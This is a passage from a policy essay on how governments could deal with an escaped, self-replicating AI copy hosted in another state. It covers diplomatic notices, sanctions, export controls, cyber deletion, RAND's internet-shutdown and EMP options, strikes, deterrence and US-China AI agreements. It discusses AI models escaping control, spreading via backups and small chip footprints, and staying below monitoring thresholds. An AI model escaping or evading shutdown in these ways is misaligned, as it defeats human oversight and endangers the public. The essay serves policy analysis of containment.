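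The convention was also written for human offenders. Its crimes require intent, and states can't extradite a program. If a person had stolen the copy, or a hosting company had knowingly helped it, the host state could prosecute them. For an escaped copy, the rules on evidence would be more useful, because investigators could request the server's logs and stored files. Members must give their police the power to remove data or make it inaccessible during a search. A host state could use that power to delete a copy lawfully, but it could still refuse a foreign request for deletion.

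### Asking, then sanctioning

The mildest response is to tell the host state that a rogue AI is running on its territory and ask the state to shut it down. In 2021 another UN expert group said that the affected state should notify the host, which should acknowledge the notice and take reasonable steps. The affected state can send a notice without accusing the host of responsibility. The files that the United States sent Russia after the Geneva summit are a precedent.

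A notice carries little risk of escalation, and it makes it hard for the host to claim ignorance afterwards. But it gives a dishonest host time to duplicate the weights, and the evidence in it may reveal how the sender found the copy. The sender also has to know which state to ask. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the American research institute RAND, participants played a president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. RAND told them only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. One of the exercise's main findings was that governments need proper attribution to shape an international response.

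Sanctions on hosting and payment companies are the next step. They have cut some gangs' income, but it isn't clear that they have made any host state give up its hackers. Retaliation is likely to be mostly economic. An AI copy also raises the problem of whom to sanction. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that North Korean hackers had used to mix their coins with other people's. Two years later a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not block the program's unchangeable parts, because code that nobody could own or control was not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

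A copy without an owner might escape designation for a similar reason, though a developer could still own its weights. The company that owned the server would be easier to designate. Stablecoin issuers could also freeze any of their coins the copy held.

### Cutting off chips and cloud services

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It tightened the limits again just before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends tracking where high-end chips go and building location checks into them. These measures might also help investigators find a large copy of a rogue AI.

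But an export ban can't remove chips that are already in the country. The biggest Qwen model in the replication tests ran on two H100s, and almost any state with a data center could spare those. A ban would therefore do more to limit the number of copies than to stop the first one. It would also affect the host's companies and universities, so the host would probably see it as an attack on its whole economy. China could retaliate, because other countries depend on it for rare earth metals.

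Withdrawing cloud services is more precise. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit from some cloud and AI services after press reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians, but the unit had reportedly already begun moving its data. An AI copy could leave just as quickly if it had somewhere else to go. Cutting off cloud services would work best against a copy that rented its chips from a foreign company, which could switch it off without the host's help.

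### Disrupting a copy from abroad

A foreign government could also break into the server and delete the copy. U.S. Cyber Command did something similar in 2021 when it hijacked the traffic to REvil's website. A successful operation could stop the copy faster than any diplomatic request, but the AI could run again from a backup elsewhere. The host state might also mistake the intrusion for spying or preparation for a larger attack.

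The Corfu Channel judgment counts against such operations. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence. The court unanimously found that this violated Albania's sovereignty. The court treated Albania's failure to do its duty as an extenuating circumstance, but not as a justification.

States can now make a stronger legal argument, that their response is a countermeasure, meaning an otherwise illegal act taken to make another state stop breaking the law. A countermeasure must be proportionate and cannot involve force. American and British doubts about due diligence are a problem for this argument, because if tolerating a copy breaks no binding rule, there is no violation to justify a countermeasure.

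Britain can avoid this problem because it holds that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids every remote intrusion. Other governments could plead necessity, which requires a grave and imminent danger that they cannot avert in any other way. A state cannot use that plea if it contributed substantially to the danger, which could be a problem for a government whose own laboratory let the copy escape.

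The options get much worse if copies have spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also a RAND study, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice. It assumes an AI that threatens the survival of humanity or the American government, which is far beyond any copy known to exist. It considers two kinds of program that could fight such an AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the chips the AI needed, while a "hunter/killer" would look for the AI and delete it. Both are speculative, and both could get out of control, leaving the host state with a second unauthorized program on its computers.

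Vermeer also looked at three ways to shut down the internet:

- The government could disable the 13 root servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of their 12 operators are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other computers keep copies of the list, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
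- It could stop the largest networks from announcing their routes to each other. That would require control of nearly all of them at once, and many are outside the United States.
- It could disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 such exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables, as well as private connections and satellites.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to find and remove the copies without the internet. Hospitals, banks and power companies would also be cut off.

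### Physical attacks and deterrence

There is at least one precedent for bombing hackers. In May 2019 Israel said it had stopped a cyberattack by Hamas and then destroyed the building in Gaza where the hackers worked. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and airstrikes, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if a state bombed a data center in peacetime.

International law allows force in self-defense against an armed attack. Stealing money or passwords would not qualify, but large-scale deaths caused by an AI copy might. Some states, including the United States, claim a right to strike a private group if the host state is unwilling or unable to stop it, but others reject that claim. A strike could destroy the chips in one building, but it would also kill people, might start a war, and would leave any copies elsewhere running.

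The most extreme measure in Vermeer's study is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below. He estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 explosions. Nobody can predict how much damage the explosions would do, because even ordinary buildings weaken the pulse. For example, a metal-sided building without windows cuts it to about a tenth. Other nuclear powers would probably think they were under attack and retaliate.

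Vermeer concludes that none of the three kinds of option he considers is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center, which he thinks would be better when the targets are known. A host state could cut the power in minutes without firing at anyone, so its cooperation would be very valuable.

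A government could try to secure that cooperation with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states can deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage their projects, using methods that range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that the AI superpowers are already in this position. The paper is about states' own projects, but it also warns that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state. A government could use the same reasoning to threaten a host that sheltered a dangerous copy.

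Karl Mueller and two colleagues at RAND soon questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation responds to a visible attack, while sabotage would come first and depend on a guess about what a rival's project might become. An attacker targeting a copy of a rogue AI would also have to guess whether the host state was protecting it, was searching for it, or had already deleted it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists war between great powers among the main dangers of AI, alongside loss of control. A strike on a data center meant to prevent loss of control could start such a war.

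Mueller has since co-written an alternative proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which would have the United States concentrate on resilience and on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes. Applied to a sheltered copy, this would mean making hospitals, banks and power grids harder to attack, which doesn't require the host's agreement. But it would take years, and the copy would still be running.

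Deterrence by sabotage seems least suited to the copies themselves, because a copy on two chips can be moved, unlike the huge data center needed to build the most advanced AI. Supporters could answer that the threat is aimed at the host government, whose own data centers can't be moved either. That threat might persuade a small state with a few valuable data centers, but it would be much less credible against Russia, China or North Korea, which all have nuclear weapons.

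### What the United States and China agreed

For those countries, talks are the more realistic option. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their AI talks in Beijing in May ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September their governments held a first formal AI dialogue, while Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

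Two commitments from Xi's visit to Washington that month are in writing. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House published nearly the same commitments and added that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term that China's list does not use.

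Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security, which might not include a copy that robbed a few companies.

The later promises appear to have been only spoken. At the Shenzhen summit on November 19, the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance. Trump said they also discussed superintelligence, but they did not go into what the term meant. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained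 how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

None of this obliges either country to shut down an unauthorized copy or even to answer a question about one. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Still, either country could use the channel to notify the other. If China told the United States through it that a copy was attacking Chinese hospitals from a server in Virginia, the American government could no longer say it did not know.

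### Laws and treaty proposals

No treaty or national law in force appears to address states that host unauthorized AI copies. Existing AI rules and lawsuits are mostly directed at the people who build and use the systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards.

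Blycha and colleagues want governments to set up legal registries that tie every AI agent to a responsible person or company and allow the agent's authority to be withdrawn. They warn that unregistered agents that can replicate themselves are likely to contribute to economic instability if states do not act. A registry would help a host state recognize unauthorized copies, but it would do little if the state chose not to look for them. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that participants outside the system are one of the proposal's limits.

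In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work, published a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence too early. It may be the nearest thing to a rule for host states. Members would put large groups of AI chips under international monitoring and could take action against countries whose projects threatened the treaty's purpose. But monitoring would begin at the equivalent of about 16 H100s, eight times what the biggest Qwen model needed to run.
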